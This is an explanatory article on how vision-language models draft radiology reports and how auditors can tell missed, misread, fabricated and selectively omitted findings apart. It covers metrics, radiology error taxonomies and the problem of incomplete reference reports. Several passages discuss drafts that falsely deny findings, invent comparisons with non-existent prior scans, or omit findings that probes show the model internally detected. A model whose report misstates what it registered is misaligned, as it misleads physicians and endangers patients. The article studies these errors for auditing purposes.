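# Omission versus misstatement in AI-generated medical image reports: telling missed, fabricated and selectively omitted findings apart

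## How a model writes an imaging report and how the report can go wrong

In a radiology report, a radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading medical images, describes what an X-ray or scan shows and what it means for the patient. Vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and produce text, can now draft this report directly from the image. The draft can leave out something the image shows or include a statement the image does not support. Each of these errors has more than one possible cause.

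A radiologist edits the draft before it becomes part of the patient's record. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, Palmer (2026) reported for STAT News that the new tools process the entire image and draft many of its findings, whereas older software highlighted a spot for the radiologist to write up. Some US practices were already using the new tools in research studies, although the Food and Drug Administration had authorized none by June 2026.

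### What a report contains and who acts on it

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a standard layout. The report opens with the patient's details and the clinical reason for the scan. The body describes the findings, notes anything that limited the examination, answers the referring physician's question and compares the images with any earlier ones. Unless the report is brief, it ends with an impression, which gives a diagnosis or a short list of possible diagnoses and suggests further tests if the radiologist thinks they would help.

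The referring physician, who ordered the scan, shares responsibility for obtaining the result and acts on it. According to *Radiology reporting*, the dictated report is usually the radiologist's only chance to give that physician conclusions and advice. Some findings are too urgent for the usual channels, and the College's examples include pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

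Reports also record what is absent. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) tells radiologists who want to rule out a pneumothorax to write "there is no evidence of pneumothorax". A physician who reads that sentence has a reason to stop looking for one, which they would not have if the report didn't mention pneumothorax.

A finding is one observation about the image, such as "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung), and audits count errors by finding. Radiologists also call negative observations findings, as *Radiology reporting in rectal cancer using magnetic resonance imaging* notes, so an auditor has to check the abnormalities a report says are absent as well as those it says are present.

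### From image to text

Most report-writing models combine an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, built by Microsoft for chest X-rays. Its encoder divides an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels into 37 rows of 37 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. It then produces 1,369 visual tokens, one for each square. Each token is a list of numbers that summarises what the square contains in the context of the rest of the image.

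The projector, a much smaller network, converts the visual tokens into the numerical format that the language model uses for text. In *CWCD*, Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) call the converted tokens "visual words" because the language model can process them in the same sequence as ordinary text.

The language model then writes the report one token at a time, a text token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the report and repeats the step. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

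$$P(r \mid v, u) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t})$$

Here *v* stands for the visual tokens, *u* for the written instructions, *r<sub>t</sub>* for the token at step *t*, and *r<sub><t</sub>* for everything the model has written before that step. The formula doesn't require the next word to depend on *v*. If the preceding words make a continuation likely, the model can produce it while making little use of the image.

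CT scans are harder for this design to handle because each scan is a stack of cross-sectional slices. The model in Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) accepts at most 85 slices, or 21,760 visual tokens. When a study has more, the software samples 85 at equal intervals. A small nodule that appears only in the skipped slices never reaches the language model, so improving the writing stage cannot get it into the report.

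The model learns to write from radiologists' past reports. Developers give it an image and the radiologist's report on it, and adjust the network to make each next token of that report more probable. Bannur and colleagues used 510,848 training examples from 226,077 patients. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. This training rewards a model for reproducing what radiologists wrote, which is not quite the same as describing what the image shows. The model also learns the reports' style. When Google tested MedGemma on report writing, it used the version from before the final training stage, because that version followed the style of the MIMIC-CXR reports more closely and the scoring was sensitive to style.

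Comparison with earlier scans is the easiest of these inherited habits to trace. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) found comparison keywords such as "unchanged" in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports, though a few of the matches, such as "bony change", describe the image itself. A model trained on one image per report learns that "unchanged" is a common word but isn't given the earlier scan it refers to. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) reproduces drafts that a MedGemma model wrote without access to earlier studies. They include "Stable cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and "Unchanged position of the right-sided central venous catheter". Bannur and colleagues tested the explanation directly by training a version of their model without earlier scans. It still made comparisons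 at close to the background rate of the dataset, about 75%. A version trained with earlier scans made far fewer comparisons when the researchers withheld those scans.

Writing one finding may lead a model to add another in a similar way. Srivastava and colleagues used 100 chest X-rays to measure attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next. Attention to the image fell as the report grew longer, while attention to the text already written rose. They suggest this is why a model that has just written "cardiomegaly" may add pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) without visual evidence. Both accompany heart failure, so they often appear together in training reports. The researchers measured the fall in attention, but its link to invented findings is still a hypothesis. Their method, which writes each anatomical section afresh and favours words that depend on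 the relevant part of the image, improved accuracy. This fits the hypothesis, although the method changes several things at once.

### Measuring accuracy

To score a report, an auditor needs a reference standard, a record of what the image shows. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, used CT scans for this purpose. They studied 478 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT on the same day, and compared X-ray reports from five models with the CT results. For MedGemma and pleural effusion, their figures give these counts:

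| | CT shows an effusion | CT shows no effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Report states an effusion | 145 | 69 |
| Report does not state one | 57 | 207 |

*Sensitivity*, also called *recall*, is the share of patients with the finding whose reports state it, here 145 of 202 (71.8%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the finding whose reports do not state it, here 207 of 276 (75.0%). *Precision* is the share of stated findings that are true, here 145 of 214 (67.8%). *F1* combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.70.

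Precision and recall can differ widely. Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, reported an effusion for 43 of the 202 patients who had one and for 27 who did not. Its precision was 61%, not far below MedGemma's, but its recall was only 21%. A radiologist who checked only the effusions mentioned in the drafts would find the two models similar and would not learn that Lingshu had left out about four in five effusions.

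An F1 score doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly omissions or mostly false findings. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) reports similar F1 scores for lung opacity (0.494) and emphysema (0.456). For lung opacity, precision was 0.545 and recall 0.453, so the model left out more than half of the true cases. For emphysema, precision was 0.346 and recall 0.667, so about two-thirds of the model's mentions were false.

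Calculating specificity requires counting everything that a report correctly does not state, which has no natural limit in free text. Lim and colleagues could calculate it because they had fixed a list of 15 abnormalities in advance. For whole reports, precision and recall are usually more practical.

The last common measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies when a system gives each case a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two patients with a pneumothorax score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without one score 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with the pneumothorax scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

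### An invented chest X-ray

The following case is invented. A patient with no earlier imaging has a chest X-ray that shows a right pleural effusion, an enlarged heart, a small left pneumothorax and a healed rib fracture. A model writes this draft:

> Right pleural effusion. Enlarged heart. Right lower lobe opacity. No pneumothorax. Unchanged since the prior study.

| Item | What is true | What the draft contains | Result |
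|---|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion | Present | Stated | Correct |
| Enlarged heart | Present | Stated | Correct |
| Right lower lobe opacity | Absent | Stated | False finding |
| Small left pneumothorax | Present | "No pneumothorax" | Unreported finding, with a false denial |
| Healed rib fracture | Present | Nothing | Unreported finding, with silence |
| Change since the prior study | No prior study exists | "Unchanged" | Comparison without a basis |

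The draft states three abnormalities, and two are real, so its precision is 67%. The image shows four, so recall is 50% and F1 is 0.57. These scores leave out the invented comparison. They also give the pneumothorax and the old fracture equal weight, although only the pneumothorax might need urgent treatment.

A physician who had only the draft could not tell its true sentences from its false ones. Clear prose is no guide to a report's reliability. In the study by Lim and colleagues, thoracic radiologists gave high marks for clarity in 88.0% of ratings of Lingshu's reports and 78.1% of ratings of human radiologists' reports. Yet they recorded an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 43.0% of ratings for Lingshu and 13.9% for the humans.

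Comparing the draft with the image would show the errors but not their causes. The right lower lobe opacity may be a fabricated finding, which the model added with no basis in the image because opacities and effusions often appear together in reports. It may instead be a misread finding, if the model mistook the upper edge of the effusion for diseased lung. The pneumothorax may be a missed finding, which the model shows no sign of having registered, perhaps because the thin line at the lung's edge was lost in encoding. Or the model may have registered the pneumothorax and still written the usual sentence saying there is none. That would make it a selectively omitted finding, a term that does not imply intent. The rib fracture may also have been either missed or selectively omitted.

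Evidence suggests that a report can lack information that is present in the model that wrote it. In *SelfCue*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect 18 abnormalities from the internal activations of a CT report generator. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.739 for the generator's written reports.

The cause of an error determines what a developer should change. The phrase "unchanged since the prior study" comes from the training text, and *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes reducing this kind of error by editing that text. In 43.0% of drafts, its model referred to earlier reports it had never received. After the researchers deleted such sentences from the training reports and retrained the model, these references fell by 99.8%, but a measure of clinical accuracy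 also fell by 4.0%. A better image encoder would not have fixed that error, but it might fix a missed pneumothorax. If the model had registered the pneumothorax, however, the fault would lie in how it turns its internal state into words, and a hospital that paid for a better encoder could still receive drafts that say "no pneumothorax".

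## Classifying the errors: radiology's categories and what they lack for machines

Radiologists have classified their own errors for decades, and an auditor of machine-written drafts can borrow much of that work. The broadest division is between perceptual and cognitive errors. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) defines a perceptual error as a failure to see an important abnormality. In a cognitive error, the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges its meaning or importance. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that perceptual errors make up 60–80% of the total and that their rate varies little between types of scan.

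To apply these definitions, an auditor has to know what the radiologist saw. Most studies of radiologists' errors have only the images and the report, so researchers have to infer it. An auditor who has only an X-ray and a model's draft report likewise has to infer what the model detected.

### Sorting radiologists' errors by cause

In 1992 Renfrew and co-authors sorted 182 cases from the problem case conferences of a US teaching hospital. According to Brady, the most common categories were under-reading, in which the radiologist missed the abnormality, and faulty reasoning, which included misinterpretation, too short a list of possible diagnoses, and over-reading (treating something normal on the image as abnormal). Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, attribute 43% of Renfrew's cases to false negative or false positive readings, a figure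 that combines the two errors an auditor most needs to separate.

Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, extended the scheme to twelve types, and radiologists now use their classification more than any other. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the classification was built. Two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations from 2002 to 2010 with delayed diagnoses and found 1,269 errors. The percentages below are shares of those errors.

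| Type | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The abnormality was visible, but the report did not mention it | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist saw the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause | 9% |
| Location | The abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often at the edge of the image | 7% |
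| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied too much on an earlier report | 6% |
| Prior examination | The radiologist did not consult earlier images or reports | 5% |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist saw the abnormality but did not know what it meant | 3% |
| Technique | The limits of the examination hid the abnormality | 2% |
| History | The radiologist had wrong or incomplete clinical information | 2% |
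| Complacency | The radiologist saw something and over-read it | 1% |
| Complication | A procedure harmed the patient | Under 1% |
| Poor communication | A correct report did not reach the referring physician | 0.08% |

Reviews disagree about these numbers. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) gives 82% for under-reading and 44% for satisfaction of search, and notes that its column adds up to more than 100% because some errors occurred together. These are probably shares of examinations rather than of errors. The two under-reading percentages then describe roughly the same number of events, since 82% of 656 examinations is 538 and 42% of 1,269 errors is 533. Anyone comparing a model with "the human rate" of under-reading has to check which denominator the rate uses. Neither figure is the chance that a radiologist misses a given finding, because every examination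 in the sample contained an error.

Under-reading is also only half of the unreported findings. Waite and colleagues count a further 42% of errors in which the radiologist missed something for an identifiable reason, such as satisfaction of search or a poor clinical history, bringing the total to 84% of all errors. False findings, classed as complacency, make up only 1% because Kim and Mansfield selected cases with delayed diagnoses. A healthy patient whose report describes a nodule that isn't there does not have a delayed diagnosis, so that report would not have entered the sample. The 1% therefore doesn't show that radiologists rarely report things that are absent.

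Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, object that Kim and Mansfield's twelve types do not follow the order in which errors arise. Their DAC scheme has three stages: data, analysis and communication. Data errors occur when the radiologist lacks the right images or background information. Analysis errors are failures to detect a finding or to characterise one already detected. Communication errors occur when the result does not reach the physician or patient properly. When they regroup the twelve types by stage, data errors account for 16% of the total, detection for 70%, characterisation for 13% and communication for almost nothing.

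This order also suits a model, which takes in data, analyses it and produces text. If the software skips the CT slice that shows a nodule, the omission is a data error. A selectively omitted finding would belong under communication, because the model had detected the finding but left it out of the text. But the evidence from radiologists is of almost no help with errors of this kind. Kim and Mansfield's 0.08% is one error in 1,269, and it concerned the delivery of a correct report.

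### What eye tracking adds

Kundel and Nodine classified missed lung nodules by recording where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays, a method described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. A miss was a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule. It was a recognition error if the gaze rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, because they assumed the radiologist had not picked the nodule out from its background. If the gaze stayed longer, they classed the miss as a decision error, in which the radiologist had recognised something there but had not judged it to be a nodule. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

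The line between recognition and decision errors is partly a convention. Waite and colleagues give thresholds from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image, and a different threshold would move cases from one group to the other. Gaze is also indirect evidence, because people can look at an object without noticing it. Still, other measurements suggest that radiologists register something about many of the nodules they do not report. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, reports that radiologists looked at 65% of unreported nodules for more than a second. When they looked at an unreported nodule, they did so for an average of 3.1 seconds, but they made 50% to 80% of their correct decisions to pass over a normal area within the first second.

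Waite and colleagues explain that researchers usually label every omission "perceptual" because hospitals do not routinely track radiologists' eyes, although strictly only search and recognition errors are perceptual. The 60–80% figure for perceptual errors therefore probably includes many findings that radiologists looked at and dismissed. If Kundel and Nodine's proportions held for Kim and Mansfield's cases, decision errors would make up about 38% of the total (45% of 84%). This is only a rough illustration, since searching for nodules in an experiment is quite unlike reading the mix of bone X-rays and scans that Kim and Mansfield reviewed.

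Because a model that drafts reports has no gaze to record, researchers can instead examine its internal activations, as Liang and colleagues did with probes. A later section discusses how well such tests can separate missed findings from selectively omitted ones.

### Errors, discrepancies and the RADPEER scale

Calling something an error implies that there was a correct answer and that the radiologist should have reached it. Brady points out that radiologists can often legitimately disagree, and prefers "discrepancy" for those cases. Sorantin and colleagues define discrepancies as reasonable differences of opinion about a finding or diagnosis, and add that both opinions may be wrong.

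Such differences are common even among specialists. Brady describes a 2010 study in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' readings and 32% of their own. A difference between a draft and one radiologist's report is therefore a discrepancy until better evidence shows which is right. But no reasonable radiologist would agree with a draft that compares the image with an earlier study when the patient has never had one, so that can be called an error.

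RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scoring system for peer review, measures discrepancies. A radiologist re-reads a colleague's case and gives the original interpretation a score:

- 1: the reviewer agrees with it.
- 2: the reviewer disagrees, on a point that radiologists would not ordinarily be expected to get right.
- 3: the reviewer disagrees, on a point that radiologists should get right most of the time.

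The reviewer adds "a" to a 2 or 3 if the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant and "b" if it is likely to be. Studies from before 2016 may use a fourth score, for errors on points that radiologists should get right almost every time. The unacceptable, clinically significant misses that Lim and colleagues recorded correspond to a 3b. Many departments have since moved from scoring to peer learning, in which colleagues discuss errors without grading them.

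RADPEER is useful for judging how serious a discrepancy is, but it does not record what kind of error it is. A draft that leaves out a large pneumothorax and a draft that invents one can both receive a 3b. The score also applies to the whole interpretation, so an auditor cannot tell from it how many findings were wrong. The difference between a 2 and a 3 depends on how hard the point was to get right, which makes little sense for a fabricated finding because the image contains nothing that was hard to see.

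### Categories for machine-written drafts

Researchers who evaluate models have mostly classified the text of the report and set aside what the reader saw. The simplest scheme has two categories. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* calls missed clinically relevant findings omission errors and unsupported or hallucinated findings commission errors.

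*ReXErr*, by Rao, Zhang and colleagues, lists the six categories of a finer scheme by Yu and colleagues: a false prediction of a finding, an omission of a finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference report does not contain, and the omission of a comparison that describes a change. Yu and colleagues used these categories to build ReXVal, a set of 200 reports that clinicians compared with reference reports, marking each error as clinically significant or insignificant. A "false prediction" is therefore a finding that the reference report lacks, though the image may still show it.

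Rao and colleagues had a different purpose. They wanted large numbers of faulty reports on which developers could train error-checking software, so they instructed GPT-4o, a language model, to insert three errors into each of a set of real chest X-ray reports. With three radiologists they chose twelve categories of error:

- Content the model adds or reverses: adding a medical device, false prediction, false negation.
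- Details the model alters: the name of a device, the position of a device, severity, location, measurement.
- Faults of language: repetition, contradiction, a word replaced by one that sounds the same, a typing error.

A false negation turns a positive finding into a denial. In one example from Rao and colleagues, "Severe acute pulmonary edema" becomes "No pulmonary edema". They write that their list incorporates all six of Yu's categories, yet none of the twelve instructions removes a finding without denying it, and none adds or removes a comparison. Software trained on these reports would therefore see examples of false denials but not of omitted findings. Omissions are also hard to fit into their second dataset, which labels reports sentence by sentence, because an omitted finding has no sentence to label.

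Another of their examples fits two categories. The original report describes calcified plaques on both sides of the chest, and the altered report describes them only on the right. Rao and colleagues label this a change of location. But the patient's physician would not learn about the plaques on the left, so an auditor who counts each finding separately would record an unreported finding.

Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, add clinical risk to the classification of errors. Working with physicians, they defined twelve error types specific to radiology and rated each as low, medium or high risk. They applied this taxonomy to three models' reports on 685 expert-annotated chest X-ray cases and used it to build a score called CREST, the Clinical Risk-weighted Error Score for Text-generation.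 Unlike a simple count of errors, a risk-weighted score can rank a draft with one dangerous error below a draft with several trivial ones. However, an error's risk level describes its consequences and is not evidence of its cause.

Two more recent schemes come closer to separating errors by cause. One, *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026), checks the statements in ultrasound reports and scores missed findings, wrong statements and unsupported extras separately. The split between "wrong" and "extra" resembles the one between misread and fabricated findings. But a language model assigns these labels by comparing the report with a template of trusted evidence, so an "extra" opacity could still be a misreading of something visible that the template does not describe as an opacity.

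In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, two radiologists classified models' poorly rated answers to examination questions. Their error types include "image ignored", for answers that show no evidence of an attempt to interpret the images, and separate types for missed, misdescribed and hallucinated lesions. Few other schemes have a type like "image ignored", which makes a claim about how the model produced its answer. But the radiologists had to judge this from the answer's wording, and a model can write a fluent description of an image it has barely used.

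### Matching the two sets of categories

The table below matches the categories for radiologists to the categories for machines. Where no category fits exactly, it gives the nearest.

| What went wrong | Kim and Mansfield | Yu and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding, with silence | Under-reading, or a type that names the reason, such as satisfaction of search | Omission of finding | None |
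| Selectively omitted finding, with silence | Under-reading | Omission of finding | None |
| Unreported finding, with a false denial | Under-reading | Omission of finding | False negation |
| Misread finding | Faulty reasoning, lack of knowledge or complacency | False prediction | False prediction |
| Fabricated finding | None | False prediction | False prediction, added device |
| Real finding with a wrong detail | None | Wrong location, wrong severity | Changed location, severity, measurement or device |
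| Comparison with a study that does not exist | None | Comparison not in the reference report | None |
| Change since an earlier study left out | Prior examination | Omission of comparison | None |
| Correct report that does not arrive | Poor communication | None | None |

Missed and selectively omitted findings share a label in every column. In Kim and Mansfield's scheme, that label is under-reading, but reviewers disagree on whether the term describes the report or the radiologist's perception. Brady defines it as an abnormality "visible, but not reported", which describes the report. Pesapane and colleagues define it as a visible finding that the radiologist missed, which describes what the radiologist perceived. Both definitions accompany the same 42% figure.

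Using one label for both causes of omission does limited harm when a person reads the image. Pesapane and colleagues recommend checklists against under-reading, and a checklist might help both a radiologist who did not look at the lung apex and one who looked but moved on too soon. For a model, the two causes call for different repairs, and a shared label gives a developer little help in choosing between them. An auditor who describes every omission as "missed" is also making an untested claim about the model.

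Radiology's categories for human error include none for fabricated findings. Over-reading is the nearest, but radiologists define it in ways that assume the reader saw something. Sorantin and colleagues define it as noticing a finding and attributing it to the wrong cause, and Iannessi and colleagues place it among mistakes about an "identified finding". Eye-tracking evidence supports this assumption. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, radiologists' gaze clusters densely on the places where they report nodules that do not exist, much as it does on real ones. Even in the "creative reading" that Waite and colleagues mention, the radiologist mistakes overlapping shadows on the film for a nodule.

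Radiologists sometimes sign statements that have no basis in the image. Brady notes that speech recognition software can introduce errors into dictated reports, and that a radiologist may fail to correct them. But Brady adds that neither Renfrew's study nor Kim and Mansfield's identified badly written reports as a source of error, so their categories were never meant to cover such statements. Text without a visual basis is a much more central risk for a language model. The word "unchanged" in the drafts about patients with no available earlier scan did not come from misjudging a shadow. If an auditor files a fabricated finding under over-reading, the developer may conclude that the model misinterprets images and try to fix the wrong part of it.

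The categories for machines avoid this mistake by leaving out cause. "False prediction" covers both a fabricated opacity and a misread one. An auditor can therefore apply the label safely from the report's text and a reference standard, but has to add the cause separately, with evidence for it.

### False denials

If the image shows a pneumothorax and the draft contains the words "no pneumothorax", the draft contains both a miss and a misstatement. In a scheme with only omission and commission errors, one auditor might class this as an omission because the draft doesn't report the pneumothorax, another might class it as a commission because the image doesn't support the sentence, and a third might count it as one of each.

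The simplest solution is to count the finding once, as unreported, and record in a separate column whether the draft denied it or did not mention it. The total of unreported findings then stays comparable between models, and the auditor can still pick out the denials.

The separate column also corrects for differences in style. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the median radiologist's report had 5 words and the median MedGemma report had 275. A 5-word report can contain very few denials, true or false, so most of the findings it misses will be unmentioned rather than denied. A long report that covers the chest region by region can include many more false denials. Two models could therefore miss the same number of findings but differ greatly in how many they deny.

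Auditors also need a rule for general statements, which can deny a finding without naming it. "The lungs are clear" rules out pneumonia, for example, and "No acute abnormality" rules out a new pneumothorax but not a healed fracture. A workable rule is to record a false denial when the statement plainly rules out the finding, and silence otherwise.

A model may write "no pneumothorax" with little regard to the image because the phrase is so common in training reports, just as a radiologist may leave it in from a template. A denial therefore doesn't show that the model checked the image for the finding and ruled it out, and the cause of a false denial is as uncertain as the cause of an omission.

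### Sorting the errors in the invented report

The following procedure sorts a draft's errors into this report's categories. Steps 1, 2 and 4 require the draft, a reference standard and the patient's record. Steps 3 and 5 require testing the model.

1. List the findings in the reference standard and the statements in the draft. Check any statement about something other than the current image, such as an earlier study, against the patient's record.
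2. Look for each abnormality the draft states in the reference standard. If it is there but the draft has the wrong side, size or severity, record a wrong detail. If it is not there, record a false finding.
3. Test whether each false finding depends on something visible in the image. If it does, and the model has interpreted that feature wrongly, call it misread. If the tests indicate that it has no basis in the image, call it fabricated. **Needs tests beyond reading the report.**
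4. Look for each finding in the reference standard among the draft's statements. If the draft does not state it, record an unreported finding, and note whether the draft denies it or is silent.
5. Test whether the model had registered each unreported finding. If it had, call the finding selectively omitted. If suitable tests detect no sign of it, call it missed. **Needs tests beyond reading the report.**

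The invented draft reads: "Right pleural effusion. Enlarged heart. Right lower lobe opacity. No pneumothorax. Unchanged since the prior study." The effusion and the enlarged heart are both real and pass step 2. The rest of the draft contains four errors:

| Error | Result from reading and checking | What tests would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Right lower lobe opacity | False finding (step 2) | Misread or fabricated (step 3) |
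| Left pneumothorax | Unreported finding, with a false denial (step 4) | Missed or selectively omitted (step 5) |
| Healed rib fracture | Unreported finding, with silence (step 4) | Missed or selectively omitted (step 5) |
| "Unchanged since the prior study" | Comparison without a basis (step 1) | Nothing: no earlier study exists for the model to have misread |

Until someone tests the model, an auditor should record the opacity as a false finding of unknown cause. The model may have misread the edge of the effusion, but nothing in the draft rules out fabrication. The auditor should likewise record the pneumothorax and the fracture as "unreported, cause unknown".

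## Establishing what the image shows

Unlike the invented example, a real audit seldom comes with a list of what the image shows. The usual reference standard is the report that one radiologist wrote on the same image during ordinary care, which is free and exists for almost every past examination. But the radiologist was answering a particular physician's question, and may have missed some findings or chosen not to mention others.

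Gaps in the radiologist's report distort the count of both kinds of error. If a draft states a real finding that the radiologist left out, the comparison records a false finding. If the draft leaves it out too, the comparison records nothing, because, as Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues point out in *RadRef* (2026), neither text contains evidence of the omission. Suppose the radiologist in the invented case reported the effusion, the enlarged heart and the pneumothorax but thought a healed rib fracture not worth mentioning. An auditor using that report would not learn that the draft had omitted the fracture, and would mark down a better draft for including it.

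### What radiologists leave out

Chest X-rays in intensive care are often taken to check the position of a tube, and a radiologist who confirms the position may not mention a mildly enlarged heart. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) call such gaps "omission noise" and measure them in CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford University.

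They sampled 332 X-rays, stratified by age, sex and whether the original report recorded a pleural effusion. Four radiologists enrolled, but only two contributed more than five annotations, and the analysis uses those two. Working independently, with clinical notes and more than one view to hand, they rated each finding on a five-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist rated it probably or definitely present. They then calculated two rates:

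- The *omission rate* is the share of images showing a finding, according to at least one reader, whose original report did not mention it.
- The *hidden positive rate* is the share of reports not mentioning a finding whose image showed it, according to at least one reader.

| Finding | Omission rate | Hidden positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
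| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |

The omission rate and the hidden positive rate have the same numerator but different denominators, and they rank the findings in opposite orders. Reports left out enlarged hearts most often, but a report that did not mention the heart was quite unlikely to belong to a patient with an enlarged one, because the sample contained few such patients. An auditor can use the omission rate to estimate how many real findings a set of references lacks, and the hidden positive rate to help judge whether an extra finding in a draft might be true.

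The 43.8% is imprecise because it comes from only 32 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 61%. The either-reader rule also counts findings that only one radiologist saw, so some of these omissions may be false findings by a reader. As worded, both rates cover only findings the report didn't mention, so they would exclude a report that wrongly denied an enlarged heart.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the gaps to workflow and priorities, not diagnostic uncertainty. Re-reading the images cannot establish this, because a report that omits an enlarged heart reads the same whether the radiologist overlooked it or thought it unimportant.

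Their proposed remedy is a training method that treats a finding the report does not mention as unlabelled instead of absent, then corrects for unreported cases using an estimate of how common the finding really is. The correction assumes that every true case of a given finding was equally likely to be mentioned. That assumption failed for enlarged hearts, because images with unreported cases differed systematically from images with reported ones. The correction recovered no more of the unreported cases than training without it. An auditor who tried to correct a score by applying one omission rate to every image would have the same problem.

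The gaps can be much larger where reports are brief. In the emergency patients studied by Lim and colleagues, the radiologists' reports mentioned 16 of the 75 enlarged hearts found on CT (21.3%), 87 of 202 pleural effusions (43.1%) and 156 of 257 lung opacities (60.7%). Each of the five models reported at least 69% of the enlarged hearts. The number of unreported findings overstates how many the radiologists failed to see, because Korean reports are typically concise, a doctors' strike increased the workload for part of the period, and CT shows disease that an X-ray does not.

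Those reports would make a poor reference standard, whatever the reason for their gaps. MedGemma reported an enlarged heart for 131 patients, and CT confirmed 55 of them, a precision of 42%. The radiologists reported one for only 23 patients. If their reports were the reference standard, at most 23 of MedGemma's 131 findings could count as correct, so its precision could be no higher than 17.6%.

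A past report can also describe findings that aren't visible in the model's image. Kobayashi and colleagues had a radiologist check 20 of their training texts whose original reports documented the finding. The radiologist judged only 14 clinically correct, and according to the notes, the problem was overstated certainty in the original reports. The researchers suggest that the original radiologists had also seen a side view, whereas the models received only the frontal one. If a small effusion is visible only from the side, a draft based on the frontal image will appear to have omitted it.

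### How an incomplete reference changes the scores

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images show a certain finding, and that the radiologists' reports include it for 120 of them, omit it for the other 80 (40%), and contain no false cases. Model A is perfect, so its reports include the finding for all 200 images and no others. Scoring Model A against the radiologists' reports counts 80 of these correct findings as false and gives a precision of 60%.

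Model B has learned exactly when the radiologists report the finding, so its reports include it for the same 120 images as theirs. Model C's reports also include the finding in 120 of the 200 true cases, but its omissions are unrelated to the radiologists', so only 72 of those cases match the radiologists' reports.

| Model | True precision | True recall | Precision against the reports | Recall against the reports |
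|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states all 200 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| B: states the radiologists' 120 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| C: states a different 120 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model B gets a perfect score while leaving out 80 findings that Model A reports. Models B and C are equally accurate, and B scores higher only because it more closely resembles the reference.

A perfect model's precision against such reports is one minus the omission rate, however common the finding is. At the CheXpert rates, it would score about 56% for an enlarged heart and 89% for an effusion. The hidden positive rate does depend on how common the finding is. If *p* is the share of images that show it and *o* is the omission rate, then

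$$h = \frac{p\,o}{1 - p(1 - o)}$$

Here *h* is 80 of 880, or 9.1%. The example is therefore close to what the two readers found for atelectasis.

An auditor can reduce the damage with little effort by counting a finding as false only when the reference report explicitly states that it is absent, and treating findings the report doesn't mention as unknown. Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar in one analysis, keeping only cases in which the original report explicitly stated that the finding was present or absent. However, this method leaves many errors uncounted. Radiologists rarely note the absence of things nobody has suggested, so an invented pacemaker would usually be missed because the reference report wouldn't mention pacemakers.

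### When the findings agree but the wording differs

Two reports can convey the same clinical picture and still give one draft very different scores. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, worked with a radiologist to classify the habits that cause this:

- Organization: whether the report uses headings or continuous prose, and which content goes under findings and which under the impression.
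- Completeness: whether the report lists every normal and abnormal finding or condenses the normal ones and concentrates on key abnormalities.
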